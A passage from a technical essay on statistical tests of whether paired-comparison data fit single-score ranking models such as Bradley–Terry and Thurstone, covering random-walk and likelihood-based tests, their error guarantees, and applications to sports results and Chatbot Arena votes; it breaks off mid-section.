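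It is less clear whether the cause is genuine cycles, in which one team's style suits it against particular opponents. Injuries, trades and changes of form also make a pair's average margin depend on when the two teams met. In their 2024 paper, Singh and Davidov exclude merits that change over time from cyclicality, but the residual test does not distinguish between the two.

In a follow-up analysis, they look for the teams responsible. They call a triad cyclic if each team won at least half of its games against the next team in the loop, and they remove such triads until none remain. For 2023–24, this identifies 12 teams, including Denver, Milwaukee and Oklahoma City, and they conclude that intransitivity is widespread in the league. They acknowledge that the rule is generous. NBA teams meet only a few times a season, and an even split counts as part of a cycle in either direction. The rule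 would also find cyclic teams in a league that followed the score model exactly, but they don't report how many.

If cycles came from lasting differences in style, the same teams should be labelled cyclic season after season. A team labelled cyclic in one season has a 51% chance of getting the label in the next, compared with 39% for other teams. The overlap between two seasons, measured as the number of teams labelled in both divided by the number labelled in at least one, ranges from 0.13 to 0.62 and averages 0.31. If 13 of the 30 teams received the label at random each season, the overlap would be about 0.28.

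Singh and Davidov also use each season's cyclic teams as the suspects for the following season. At the 5% level, the rejection rates range from 2% to 70%, with a median of 19%, excluding one pair of seasons whose printed rates are inconsistent (fewer rejections at the 10% level than at 5%). They conclude that the misfit is widespread but the teams involved change too much to be predictable. That pattern fits temporary causes such as injuries at least as well as stable matchups.

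The 2024 paper looks for specific cycles in the 2022–23 English Premier League. The 20 teams played each other twice, and the outcome is the difference in expected goals, a measure of the quality of each side's chances. The test rejects the score model with a p-value below 0.001, and adding three cyclic triads is enough to give an acceptable fit. In one triad the fitted margins form an actual cycle, favouring Chelsea over Liverpool, Liverpool over Manchester United, and Manchester United over Chelsea. Another triad consists of Aston Villa, Brighton and West Ham.

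The third triad, Leeds, Leicester and Manchester City, has a cyclic part of similar size but no cycle, because Manchester City was so much stronger that the fitted model still favours it against both other teams. The choice of triads is not robust, because the procedure picked three out of 1,140 using only two matches per pair, and a second selection method, the lasso, picked none. The season therefore gives good evidence that team scores alone do not explain the results, but much weaker evidence about which triads are responsible.

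### From margins to wins and losses

These tests need numerical outcomes, whereas chess results without draws, votes and most preference data record only a winner. For such data Singh and Davidov (2026) propose replacing the average margin with the observed share of wins, and the score difference with the fitted Bradley–Terry probability:

R_BT = Σ k_ij (w_ij/k_ij − q_ij)².

This statistic differs from Pearson's only in its weights. Pearson divides each term by q_ij(1 − q_ij), the variance of a single result, which puts all pairs on the same scale and leads to an ordinary chi-squared distribution when there are many games. Without this division, evenly matched pairs count for more than lopsided ones, and the null distribution becomes a weighted sum whose weights depend on the unknown win probabilities. For the baseball table, R_BT is 3.18, slightly below the average of about 3.3 expected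 under Bradley–Terry, so it agrees with the classical tests.

The restricted sums for unbalanced schedules and the comparison of suspects with the rest also carry over to win/loss data. Singh and Davidov report that preliminary experiments with the win/loss versions went well, but that they are not fully satisfactory because they ignore that the data are binary. In a sparse win/loss table, the noise in each result depends on the win probability, which is hard to estimate from a single game per pair. Singh and Davidov leave a more powerful test for such data as an open problem.

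## A test with error guarantees, applied to cricket and American football

Chi-squared tests become unreliable when each pair meets only a few times, and Singh and Davidov's residual tests are better suited to margins of victory than to win/loss data. Makur and Singh developed a test for win/loss data with bounds on both error probabilities. The bounds can hold with as few as two comparisons per pair if there are many items. The test estimates scores using a random walk among the items instead of maximum likelihood, and it can treat home and away matches separately.

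### A random walk towards the winners

A marker sits on one of the items. At each step we pick one of that item's opponents at random and compare the two. If the opponent wins, the marker moves to the opponent; otherwise it stays. The marker therefore moves from i to j with probability p_ji/d, where d is a constant shared by all items. Makur and Singh make d large enough that the marker stays put at least half the time, which simplifies the proofs and doesn't change the fraction of time the marker spends on each item in the long run.

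Because each move depends only on the marker's current position, the walk is a Markov chain. If the comparison graph is connected and no win probability is 0 or 1, the share of time the marker spends on each item converges to a fixed value. These shares, π_1 to π_n, are the chain's stationary distribution. A strong item has a large share because the marker often moves to it and seldom leaves.

In the long run, the marker arrives at each item as often as it leaves. A chain is reversible if this balance also holds for each pair separately, so that moves from i to j are as frequent as moves from j to i:

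π_i p_ji = π_j p_ij.

Every Bradley–Terry table has this property. If item i has strength α_i = e^(s_i) and the shares are proportional to the strengths, the flow from i to j is proportional to α_i α_j/(α_i + α_j), which stays the same when i and j are swapped. These shares therefore balance the flows between every pair, so they are the stationary distribution. For the earlier table with p_12 = 0.6, p_23 = 0.7 and p_13 = 0.778, the shares are 0.512, 0.341 and 0.146. Without the constant d, the flow from item 1 to item 2 is 0.512 × 0.4 = 0.205, and the flow back is 0.341 × 0.6 = 0.205.

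Conversely, suppose that the chain is reversible and that p_ij + p_ji = 1. Replacing p_ji by 1 − p_ij in the balance equation and solving it gives

p_ij = π_i/(π_i + π_j),

which is the Bradley–Terry model with scores log π_i. The model therefore holds exactly when both conditions hold. Reversibility is the cycle condition in another form. By a criterion due to Kolmogorov, a chain is reversible if and only if the product of the transition probabilities around every loop is the same in both directions. This is why the triangle check of Georgakopoulos and Tyros also decides whether the chain is reversible.

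The condition p_ij + p_ji = 1 holds automatically if a comparison has no venue. In sport, however, p_ij can be the probability that i wins when visiting j, and p_ji the probability that j wins when visiting i. These probabilities describe different matches, so they need not add up to one. Their sum is less than one if hosts have an advantage.

### From residuals to a distance

Multiplying out the Bradley–Terry formula gives a residual for each ordered pair:

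r_ij = (π_i + π_j) p_ij − π_i.

All residuals are zero exactly when the compared pairs follow Bradley–Terry. Rearranging the residual shows what can make it nonzero:

r_ij = (π_j p_ij − π_i p_ji) + π_i (p_ij + p_ji − 1).

The first bracket is the net flow from j to i, which is zero if the chain is reversible. The other term is the effect of the venue. Without venues, the residual is the net flow.

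Suppose three items form a cycle in which item 1 beats item 2, item 2 beats item 3, and item 3 beats item 1, each with probability 0.7. The items are in identical positions, so π is 1/3 for each. The residual for 1 against 2 is (2/3) × 0.7 − 1/3 = 0.133. For 2 against 1 it is (2/3) × 0.3 − 1/3 = −0.133, and the other pairs give the same two values. The marker spends equal time on every item but keeps circulating from loser to winner.

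To turn the residuals into a single number, Makur and Singh add up their squares over all ordered pairs, take the square root, and divide by n times the largest share:

distance = √(Σ r_ij²) / (n π_max).

Here the sum of squares is 6 × 0.0178 = 0.107, and its square root is 0.327. Since n π_max is 1, the distance is also 0.327.

This differs from the separation distance defined earlier, which measures how far the table is from the nearest Bradley–Terry table. For the 0.7 cycle, the nearest such table has 0.5 everywhere, and the earlier distance is 0.163, half the new one. For the table with p_13 = 0.65, the shares are 0.452, 0.353 and 0.196, and every residual is 0.031 in size. The new distance is 0.056, and the earlier one is 0.039. Makur and Singh prove that, under the assumptions listed below, the ratio of the two distances lies between two constants that do not depend on n. A test can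 therefore use the residuals without searching for the nearest Bradley–Terry table.

### Why each pair needs two comparisons

Expanding the squared residual gives

r_ij² = (π_i + π_j)² p_ij² − 2π_i (π_i + π_j) p_ij + π_i².

If i wins w_ij of its k comparisons with j, the share w_ij/k is an unbiased estimate of p_ij, meaning that it equals p_ij on average. Its square overestimates p_ij² by p_ij(1 − p_ij)/k on average, because the share varies by chance. For example, with two comparisons between evenly matched items, the squared share averages 0.375, while p_ij² is 0.25.

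The test uses

w_ij(w_ij − 1) / [k(k − 1)]

instead. This is the proportion of pairs of different comparisons in which i won both. Two independent comparisons both go to i with probability p_ij², so the estimate is right on average for any k from two upwards. With a single comparison there is no second result to multiply by, and the formula becomes 0/0.

The test statistic T substitutes these estimates into the sum of squared residuals:

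T = Σ [(π̂_i + π̂_j)² w_ij(w_ij − 1)/(k(k − 1)) − 2π̂_i(π̂_i + π̂_j) w_ij/k + π̂_i²].

Here π̂ is the stationary distribution of the walk built from the observed win shares. The sum leaves out any ordered pair with fewer than two comparisons. Large values of T are evidence against Bradley–Terry.

The correction matters most when there are many items. For n equal items, uncorrected squares would add a bias of about 1/k to the statistic. This is roughly n times the increase in T from departures that the test can detect, which is of order 1/(nk). If each item in the three-item cycle wins seven of ten comparisons against the next, the uncorrected sum is 0.107, but T is only 0.044, because some of the apparent cycle is probably noise.

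T can also be negative. Its average under Bradley–Terry is slightly below zero, because π̂ is estimated from the same results and fits some of their noise. For three equal items with ten comparisons per pair, the average is about −0.04.

For items of similar strength and without venues, T ≈ 2(X² − N)/(n²k), where X² is Pearson's statistic and N = n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs, so the two statistics carry almost the same information. They differ more when strengths vary widely, because T multiplies each squared discrepancy by (π_i + π_j)², while Pearson's statistic divides it by the discrepancy's variance. If the top items are ten times as strong as the bottom ones, a discrepancy between two top items counts 100 times as much in T as an equal one between two bottom items. T could therefore miss a cycle among the weakest teams of a league.

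### What the guarantees assume

Results must be independent, and four further conditions limit how extreme the table and the schedule can be:

- For a fixed δ between 0 and 1, every win probability lies between δ/(1 + δ) and 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.1, this means between 0.091 and 0.909.
- From any group of items that holds at most half of the marker's time, the marker leaves with at least a fixed probability per step.
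- The largest number of opponents that any item has is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest.
- The largest share π_i is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest.

The condition on leaving groups excludes schedules with a bottleneck, such as two large leagues linked only by their champions, because the marker would stay in one league for a very long time. Makur and Singh also assume that the schedule does not depend on the results. A knockout tournament breaks this assumption because the results of one round determine the pairs in the next.

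If every pair meets, the limit on win probabilities implies the other three conditions. The same is true, with high probability, if each pair enters the schedule at random and the average number of opponents is at least a large enough multiple of log n. With 1,000 items and two comparisons in each direction, a complete schedule has about two million comparisons, whereas a random one needs some multiple of 14,000. Estimating the scores consistently takes a number of comparisons of the same order, so testing the model need not take many more than fitting it.

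### How the error probabilities shrink

If π were known, T would average exactly Σ r_ij². Under Bradley–Terry this average is zero, and the standard deviation of T is at most about 2/(nk) when the items are equal and the schedule is complete. The hard part of the proof is showing that estimating π adds only an error of the same order. Makur and Singh prove that π̂ is close to π even when Bradley–Terry is false, with a relative error of about 1/√(kd_max), where d_max is the largest number of opponents any item has.

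The cut-off therefore has to be a multiple of 1/(nk). Absorbing the limits in the assumptions into constants c_1, c_2 and so on, the bound on the type I error is

P(T ≥ (c_1 + u)/(nk)) ≤ exp(−c_2 min{u², nu}) + c_3/n³

for any u ≥ 0. Raising the cut-off makes a false rejection exponentially less likely, apart from a remainder that shrinks as 1/n³. With a cut-off of this order, if the true distance ε is at least a sufficiently large multiple of 1/√(nk), then

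P(no rejection) ≤ 2 exp(−c_4 min{(nkε²)², n²kε²}) + c_5/n³.

Both exponents grow with n even if k stays at two. Each item is then compared only twice with any one opponent but about 2n times in total, and the test pools small discrepancies from all the pairs. The critical threshold is therefore at most a constant times 1/√(nk), and on complete schedules no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Makur and Singh later extended the approach to other link functions.

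These results describe how the errors scale but do not give a usable cut-off. The constants are unknown, and Makur and Singh warn that the values from their proofs may be far too large for about ten items. The theorem for general schedules requires d_max to be at least (log n)⁴. With natural logarithms, this exceeds n for every n from 5 to about 5,500, so no schedule of that size can satisfy it. The requirement can be weakened to log n opponents if the bound on the squared threshold grows by a factor of √(log n). The proof for complete schedules is simpler and does not need the (log n)⁴ condition to control the noise. For a league of eight or fifteen teams, the cut-off still has to come from simulation.

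### Two ways to set the cut-off

One method sets the cut-off by simulating Bradley–Terry data. The analyst draws random strengths, generates as many results for each pair as in the real data, and computes T. After many repetitions, the cut-off is the value that T exceeds 5% of the time. In their experiments, Makur and Singh use 200 sets of strengths drawn uniformly between 0.05 and 1.05. A cut-off chosen this way controls the type I error rate at 5% on average over the random strengths, but the rate for a particular set of strengths could be higher or lower.

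The other method reshuffles the real data in two ways, so that it obeys Bradley–Terry while keeping much of its structure. To remove any effect of venue, it pools the home and away results of each pair and deals them out again at random. To remove cycles, it lets the marker walk through the actual results:

1. Start at a randomly chosen item i and draw one of its comparisons at random.
2. If i lost, move to the winner. If i won, draw again.
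3. Continue in the same way from each new item until the walk returns to i.
4. Reverse every result along the loop.

If the walk produces a loop in which item 1 lost to item 2, item 2 lost to item 3, and item 3 lost to item 1, the new data reverses all three results. Under Bradley–Terry, both loops have the same probability, by Kolmogorov's criterion. After many such reversals, any real tendency to cycle in one direction disappears. The analyst computes T for each reshuffled data set and again takes the value exceeded 5% of the time.

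Reshuffling has the advantage of needing no assumption about the scores. If there are no venues, reversing a loop leaves every item's total wins unchanged, so under Bradley–Terry a reshuffled season is exactly as probable as the real one, whatever the scores are. However, Makur and Singh prove no error bound for the resulting cut-off and leave its theory to future work.

In simulations with 10 to 100 items and 12, 24 or 36 comparisons per pair, both methods give similar cut-offs on Bradley–Terry data. The cut-offs multiplied by nk stay roughly constant, as the theory predicts. This holds for complete schedules and for sparse random ones.

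They also tried data that violate Bradley–Terry, in which every item beats every lower-ranked item with probability 0.72. Full reshuffling produced about the same cut-off as before, so it had removed the violation. Reshuffling only the venues did not remove it, because these data have no venue effect. The resulting cut-off was near the upper end of the values of T on the unshuffled data, which would leave the test with almost no power.

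These data satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and have an obvious ranking. Bradley–Terry fails only because it predicts that an item two places higher will win more often than an item one place higher.

### Cricket and NFL results

The cricket data consist of one-day internationals from 1999 to 2017. Makur and Singh removed ties, draws and matches on neutral grounds, and kept the eight teams that had played each other most often both at home and away. They computed T for the most recent year, the most recent two years, and so on up to all 19, and compared each value with both cut-offs. T was above the cut-offs for most of these windows, so the test rejects Bradley–Terry for them. These rejections are not independent, because each window contains all the shorter ones.

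For the National Football League (NFL), they applied the same procedure to the fifteen teams that played one another most from 2001 to 2016. Bradley–Terry fits these data much better than the cricket data, especially over short windows, and T exceeds the cut-offs only over longer ones. They attribute this to teams changing over the years, which means a single score per team can describe a few seasons but not sixteen. The two kinds of cut-off agree in both sports.

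The good fit over short windows is weak evidence for the model because those windows contain so little data to test it. Two NFL teams in the same division meet twice in a regular season, once at each ground, and other pairs meet at most once. If home and away matches count separately, as in the cricket data, almost no ordered pair has two results within a single season, and T leaves out pairs with fewer than two. Even a window of several years has few results for most pairs. The statistic may therefore exceed the cut-off over long windows because the teams have changed, because there is enough data to detect a misfit that was always there, or both.

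### Home advantage, changing skill or cycles

Makur and Singh attribute the cricket rejection partly to home advantage, which is clearly visible in the observed win rates. Home advantage violates the test's null hypothesis, which requires p_ij + p_ji = 1. If eight equally strong teams each win 60% of their home matches against every opponent, visitors win with probability 0.4, so p_ij + p_ji = 0.8. Each share is 1/8, every residual is −0.025, and the distance is 0.187. This is more than half the distance of the 0.7 cycle, although these teams have no cycles.

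The two kinds of violation can be separated. If each squared residual is divided by π_i before adding, the total splits exactly into a part for irreversibility and a part for the venue:

Σ r_ij²/π_i = Σ (π_j p_ij − π_i p_ji)²/π_i + Σ π_i (p_ij + p_ji − 1)².

In the example with eight equal teams, the venue part accounts for the whole total. When teams are unequal, home advantage also adds slightly to the irreversibility part. If the teams have the strengths 3.5, 2.333 and 1 from the earlier table, and playing at home multiplies a team's odds by 1.5, the log-odds of the chain around the loop sum to 0.017, compared with 0.63 for the table with p_13 = 0.65. Makur and Singh use this split in their proofs but give only the combined statistic for the cricket data, so the size of each part is unknown.

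A more direct check would be to pool each pair's home and away matches, if there are equal numbers of each. In the same three-team example, the pooled win probabilities are 0.596, 0.693 and 0.770, and their log-odds around the loop sum to about −0.004. Home advantage would barely affect a test on the pooled data, so a rejection would need another explanation. Another option is to add a home-advantage term to the model and test whether the extended model fits.

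If teams' skills change over time, the test can reject Bradley–Terry even when the model holds at every moment. Suppose team 1 beats team 2 with probability 0.9 in one season and 0.1 in the next, while team 2 beats team 3 with probability 0.75 in both. Bradley–Terry then gives team 1 a probability of 0.964 against team 3 in the first season and 0.25 in the second. Averaged over both seasons, p_12 is 0.5, p_23 is 0.75 and p_13 is 0.607. Given the first two values, Bradley–Terry requires p_13 to be 0.75. The pooled table also violates strong stochastic transitivity, although each season satisfies it on its own.

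Results close together in time are also not independent. Cricket teams usually meet in series of several matches on one tour, with much the same players. If any two results between teams i and j have correlation ρ, the estimate of p_ij² is too high by ρp_ij(1 − p_ij) on average, no matter how large k is. For eight equal teams, a correlation of only 0.04 raises T by 0.035 on average, the same as the 60% home advantage. Neither cut-off allows for this correlation, because the simulated results are independent and reshuffling breaks up the series.

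Lasting cycles would need a different cause, such as tactics that work against particular opponents. *Modeling Intransitivity in Pairwise Comparisons with Application to Baseball Data* (2023) gives this as the reason models with one skill per player can fail. The cricket and NFL tests provide no specific evidence of such cycles, since home advantage, changes in the teams and dependence within series could each explain a large T. Consistent wins against the same opponents, at both grounds and across several seasons, would be better evidence.

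### When Bradley–Terry and Borda rankings disagree

Someone who only wants a ranking may ask whether a small misfit matters. Makur and Singh compare what they call the Bradley–Terry ranking, which orders items by their shares π_i, with the ranking by Borda count. An item's Borda count is the sum of its win probabilities against all the others, so this second ranking orders items by their average chance of winning. The two rankings are the same if the Bradley–Terry model holds and every pair is compared.

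Substituting p_im = (π_i + r_im)/(π_i + π_m) into the Borda counts B_i and B_j shows how they can come apart:

B_i − B_j = (π_i − π_j) Σ_m π_m/[(π_i + π_m)(π_j + π_m)] + Σ_m [r_im/(π_i + π_m) − r_jm/(π_j + π_m)].

The first sum is positive, so without residuals the item with the larger share also has the larger Borda count. If the residual terms are negative and large enough in magnitude, the order flips.

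Borda and the chain can disagree with only three items. Let p_12 = 0.38, p_13 = 0.9 and p_23 = 0.6, which is a distance of 0.165 from Bradley–Terry. Item 1 has a Borda count of 0.38 + 0.9 = 1.28, and item 2 has 0.62 + 0.6 = 1.22, so Borda puts item 1 first. The marker spends 41.4% of its time on item 1 and 44.1% on item 2, so the chain puts item 2 first. Item 1's Borda count is high because it usually beats the weak item 3, but wins over strong items count for more in the chain. Both orders can be defended, because item 1 wins more often on average but item 2 is the favourite when the two meet.

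With more items, a smaller distance from Bradley–Terry is enough to change the ranking. Makur and Singh construct tables of n items in which two items swap places at a distance of order 1/√n. The critical threshold has the same order when the number of comparisons per pair is fixed, so a misfit near the limit of what any test can detect can still affect the ranking.

In their construction, nearly all items are evenly matched. Item 1 has a 42% chance of beating each item in one half of the field. Item 2 is evenly matched with almost every other item but nearly always loses to a group that makes up 8% of the field. Item 2's Borda count is 0.01 higher than item 1's, yet for large n the chain ranks item 1 higher. This happens because the items that beat item 2 gain slightly larger shares, and the marker almost never moves from them to item 2.

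This result has limited practical importance. A Borda count adds up n probabilities, so with 1,000 items a difference of 0.01 means the two average win probabilities differ by one in 100,000. Such a difference would be impossible to establish from realistic data and would rarely matter. Item 2's near-certain losses also break the limit on win probabilities that the test's guarantees require, because its chance of winning those comparisons shrinks towards zero as n grows.

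The disagreement also depends on how the scores are estimated. If every pair meets equally often, maximum-likelihood scores rank the items by total wins, which is the Borda order, whether or not Bradley–Terry holds. In the three-item example, maximum likelihood would rank item 1 first. On incomplete schedules the two orders can differ even if Bradley–Terry is true, because an item that has met mostly weak opponents wins more often than it would against the full field.

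## Testing whether another curve fits better: Thurstone models

If Bradley–Terry is rejected only because the logistic curve is wrong, a model with one score per item may still fit using another curve. Thurstone's normal curve is the usual alternative, but the two curves are so close that few data sets show which fits better.

### Three equally spaced items

Suppose the normal curve is correct and the scores of items 1, 2 and 3 are spaced 0.524 apart. Then p_12 and p_23 are both 0.7. Items 1 and 3 are 1.049 apart, so p_13 is 0.853. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds for items 1 and 3 would be (0.7/0.3)² = 5.44, so p_13 would be 0.845. The table repeats the calculation for other spacings. Its last column shows how many comparisons per pair the log-odds loop test would need to reject Bradley–Terry 80% of the time.

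| p_12 = p_23 | p_13, normal curve | p_13, logistic curve | Comparisons per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.694 | 0.692 | 2,000,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.853 | 0.845 | 35,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.954 | 0.941 | 4,200 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.988 | 2,300 |

The normal and logistic curves are both almost straight near 0.5, so close contests provide almost no evidence about which is right. The curves differ more in how often they predict upsets. In the last row, item 3 beats item 1 once in 193 comparisons under the normal curve and once in 82 under the logistic curve. A schedule that pairs well-matched opponents therefore collects the least useful results for choosing between the two curves.

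### A test for any chosen curve

The random-walk test cannot check the normal curve, because the walk is reversible only for Bradley–Terry tables. Makur and Singh's 2025 test uses maximum likelihood instead. Its null hypothesis is that p_ij = F(s_i − s_j) for some scores and a link function F that the analyst fixes in advance. The separation distance is defined as before, but measured to the nearest table that F can produce. The distance to Bradley–Terry is about 0.003 for the row with 0.7, compared with 0.039 for the earlier table with p_13 = 0.65.

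The test has three steps:

1. Split the results of each pair into two halves.
2. Fit the scores to the first half by maximum likelihood, giving every pair equal weight. This yields a predicted probability F̂_ij for each pair.
3. In the second half, let i win w_ij of its k′ comparisons with j, and compute

T = Σ [w_ij(w_ij − 1)/(k′(k′ − 1)) − 2F̂_ij w_ij/k′ + F̂_ij²].

The first term is the unbiased estimate of p_ij² from the random-walk test. Given the scores fitted on the first half of the data, the expected value of T is therefore Σ (p_ij − F̂_ij)², the squared distance between the true table and the fitted one. This expected value is positive even if F is correct, because the fitted scores contain estimation error. The error adds a term of order n/k, so the cut-off is a multiple of n/k.

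The guarantees again require independent results and win probabilities that stay away from 0 and 1. The curve must also have a bounded slope, and its logarithm must bend downwards by at least a fixed amount throughout the relevant range. The logistic and normal curves meet both of these conditions on the curve.

As in the random-walk test, the sum runs over ordered pairs, and here k is the number of comparisons in each order. Under every link function, the order in which the two items are listed does not affect their win probabilities. If the item listed first wins with probability 0.5 + η in every comparison, the distance is about η, and no choice of F can reduce it.

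### How the comparison graph matters

Makur and Singh prove that the critical threshold is at most a constant times 1/√(nk) for any comparison graph. This includes graphs with bottlenecks, which the guarantees for the random walk exclude, and even disconnected graphs. Scores in different components of a disconnected graph are not comparable, but the test uses only score differences between items that were compared with each other.

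The lower bounds, below which no test works reliably, do depend on the graph. To derive them, Makur and Singh start with evenly matched items and divide the graph into loops. Around each loop, they shift all the win probabilities by the same small amount in a randomly chosen direction. Each item gains against one neighbour what it loses against the other, so the best-fitting scores stay equal. A test must detect these shifts without knowing their directions. A complete graph splits into roughly n²/6 triangles, each with its own unknown direction. This makes the shifts hard to detect, and the lower bound matches the upper one.

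A graph that forms a single loop has only one unknown direction, and the lower bound falls to the order of 1/(n√k). The same lower bound applies if every item has a fixed number of opponents. For a square grid whose opposite edges join up, it is 1/√(n^(7/4) k). With 100 items in one loop, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of ten, apart from constants. Both scale as 1/√k, so the number of comparisons needed is uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

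### Checking the data as they arrive

Votes and match results accumulate over time, and analysts like to look at them before all the data are in. Repeating an ordinary test at each look makes a false rejection more likely. With five equally spaced looks, a 5% test based on a normal statistic rejects a true hypothesis about 14% of the time, and with unlimited looks it is certain to reject eventually.

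Makur and Singh give bounds that hold at all times at once. In each round, every ordered pair in the graph plays one comparison. The analyst fits the scores to the first k_1 rounds, keeps them fixed, and recomputes T after each later round. If F is correct, the probability that T ever exceeds

c_6 t n/k_1 + c_7 √E ℓ_k/k + c_8 √(n t ℓ_k/(k_1 k))

is at most ν + e^(−t). Here k counts the later rounds from the second onwards, E is the number of ordered pairs, c_6 to c_8 are constants, and ℓ_k = log(3.5(log_2 k)²/ν). The analyst chooses ν and t. For example, ν = 0.025 and t = 3.7 give a total of 5%. Because the bound covers all rounds together, the analyst may stop for any reason, including a suspiciously high T.

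The drawback of continuous checking is the factor ℓ_k, which grows extremely slowly. With ν = 0.025, it is 4.9 after two rounds, 9.5 after a thousand and 10.9 after a million. The term with n/k_1 is a more serious limit because it never shrinks as monitoring continues. A companion bound on type II errors guarantees detection only for distances above some multiple of 1/√(nk_1), so too short a first phase limits the test permanently. The bounds suggest an equal split for complete graphs and a longer first phase for a single loop.

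The proof works through the data in reverse order. Suppose item i has won three of four comparisons with j, so the estimate of p_ij² is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3) = 0.5. If we know this total but not the order of the results, each of the four is equally likely to have come last. Removing the one loss leaves three wins out of three and an estimate of 1. Removing a win, which is three times as likely, leaves two wins out of three and an estimate of 1/3. The average is (1/4) × 1 + (3/4) × (1/3) = 0.5, the same as the estimate from all four comparisons.

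Given the later totals, the expected earlier value of T is therefore the later value, so the values of T form a reverse martingale. For suitable functions of a reverse martingale, Ville's inequality bounds the chance of crossing a level at round k or any later round, using only the distribution at round k.

Makur and Singh apply this to blocks that start at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The l-th block gets a share 6/(π²l²) of the allowed error ν, and these shares add up to one. Round k is in block log_2 k, rounded down, so the cut-off needs only a log log k term.

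The argument fails if the order of the results carries information, for example because a team improves. There is also no ready-made boundary for testing after every round. Makur and Singh estimate c_7 at about 0.45 by simulation, but both this estimate and the cut-offs in their experiments are for a single look. Applying those cut-offs repeatedly would lose the guarantee.

### Simulations, chatbot votes and basketball

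Makur and Singh again set the cut-off by simulation, using 400 random sets of scores for both curves, with 15 to 55 items and 12 or 20 comparisons per pair. The cut-off for kT/n stays near 0.75 for both curves on complete graphs and is about 0.4 on grids. Drawing the scores from two separate clusters instead of one even range barely changes the cut-off.

One power experiment used the logistic curve with ten comparisons per pair and win probabilities shifted by 0.06 around loops. The new test did about as well as the random-walk test. A version that used all the data for both fitting and testing had a lower total error than either, so splitting the data helps the proof but loses some power. Because the alternatives in these experiments are cycles, the experiments do not measure how well the test tells one curve from another.

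The first real data set is Chatbot Arena votes, with the language model that gave the first answer listed first. Makur and Singh took the 5 to 21 language models that appear most often, used at most 200 comparisons per pair and dropped pairs with fewer than 30. They split the votes at random many times and computed T for each split. About 10% of the values exceeded the cut-off for small groups, and about 60% did for 21 language models. The pattern was similar for both curves. Makur and Singh conclude that a single-score model suits groups of about nine language models.

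The 60% is hard to interpret because all the splits reuse the same votes. It mainly shows how much the verdict depends on the split, and is not a probability that the model is right. Makur and Singh instead read it as an estimate of the test's power, and the remaining 40% as the chance that the data are within normal statistical deviations from Bradley–Terry.

Small groups may also fit better because the test has less power to detect misfit in them. A misfit of average size ε per ordered pair raises kT/n by k(n − 1)ε², while the cut-off does not change. Suppose voters favour the first answer by two percentage points in every pair. With 200 comparisons in each order, this adds 0.64 to kT/n for nine models and 1.6 for 21, against a cut-off of about 0.75. A small position effect could therefore make small groups appear to fit better even if one curve and one score per model described the pooled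 votes perfectly.

The second data set covers NBA games up to the 2022 season among the 12 teams with the most games since 2002. Both curves fit the most recent seasons, but rejections become more frequent as the window grows. Makur and Singh conclude that one score cannot describe a team over a long period. As with the cricket data, home advantage could also explain the rejections. If hosts win 60% of games between equal teams, home advantage adds 0.11k to kT/n, and this addition reaches 0.75 after about seven games per pair at each ground.

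### Can realistic data separate the two curves?

The three-item table understates how well large data sets can distinguish the models, because many pairs can contribute evidence. Suppose 21 items form three tiers of seven, and the normal curve gives the higher-tier item a win probability of 0.7 between neighbouring tiers and 0.853 between top and bottom. The best Bradley–Terry fit differs from each of these probabilities by only 0.004. Pearson's test would need about 4,900 comparisons per pair, or about a million in total, to reject Bradley–Terry 80% of the time. With 400 comparisons per pair, its power is about 8%.

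A wider spread of strengths helps a great deal. If neighbouring tiers win with probability 0.8, about 590 comparisons per pair are enough.

A test aimed at the shape of the curve needs fewer comparisons than a test for any misfit. Hal Stern's family of models provides a suitable alternative. In these models, as described in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026), two items score points at random, each at its own rate, and the first to reach a set number wins. A target of one point gives the logistic curve. With a high target and rescaled scores, the curve approaches the normal one. Testing whether the target is one involves only a single parameter, which reduces the requirement in the two tiered examples to about 710 and 86 comparisons per pair.

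Econometricians face the same difficulty in regressions with a yes-or-no outcome, where they call the two curves logit and probit. *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models* (Giles, 2016) summarises a study by Chen and Tsurumi that compared five criteria for choosing between them. None worked well when the two outcomes were about equally common, and the choice needed samples of at least 1,000. Choosing a curve is even harder in ranking because the scores used as the explanatory variable are themselves estimates.

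Even if we knew the curve exactly, we could not tell which noise distribution produced it. For example, Gumbel noise and its mirror image both produce the logistic curve for pairs. *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980) refers to earlier work on when different versions of Thurstone's theory are empirically indistinguishable.

### What rejecting several curves shows

A single score per item may still explain the data after both Bradley–Terry and Thurstone are rejected, because the true curve may be neither logistic nor normal. Suppose it is the cumulative Cauchy distribution, which approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly. For three equally spaced items with p_12 = p_23 = 0.7, it gives p_13 = 0.808. With enough data, a test would reject both the logistic value of 0.845 and the normal value of 0.853, even though each item has exactly one score.

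The second rejection also adds little to the first. After rescaling, the logistic and normal curves never differ by more than 0.0095, so a table's distances from the two models differ by at most that much. If the distance from Bradley–Terry is clearly larger than 0.01, Thurstone will not fit either. It is therefore unsurprising that both curves give similar results in the chatbot and basketball data.

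Testing several curves requires no correction for multiple tests if the only conclusion is that all of them are wrong. If one of them were right, rejecting them all would require rejecting the right one, which happens at most 5% of the time. The conclusion covers only the listed curves, each combined with the assumptions of independence, constant scores and no order effect. Rejecting particular curves also leaves open whether strong stochastic transitivity holds. Fang and colleagues cite Makur and Singh's tests as a way to check that condition.

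A more direct approach is to estimate the curve along with the scores. Yamasaki alternates between fitting the scores with the curve fixed and fitting the best non-decreasing curve with the scores fixed. In simulations with a true Cauchy curve, this method often predicted unseen pairs better than Bradley–Terry. With few data, however, the gain came from reduced overfitting, not from the shape of the curve.

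On real results, the estimated curve helped in football's Premier League and Major League Baseball only when the model was fitted to a small share of the data. It helped more widely on the 2025 men's tennis tour, with 457 players and 2,944 matches. Yamasaki suggests this may be because the logistic curve is wrong, but notes that the explanation is hard to verify.

Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, also leave the noise distribution unspecified, and their model can include home advantage. They prove that their estimates converge to the true values as the number of items grows, even with a fixed number of comparisons per pair. Neither method tests the one-score assumption. Evidence against that assumption has to come from data that no increasing curve can fit, such as the four-item table of car choices.

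## How many comparisons a test needs

On complete schedules, the critical threshold that Makur and Singh found for testing Bradley–Terry is of order 1/√(nk), where k counts the comparisons in each order of a pair. To get a budget, set the threshold equal to the misfit ε that the analyst wants to find, and solve for k:

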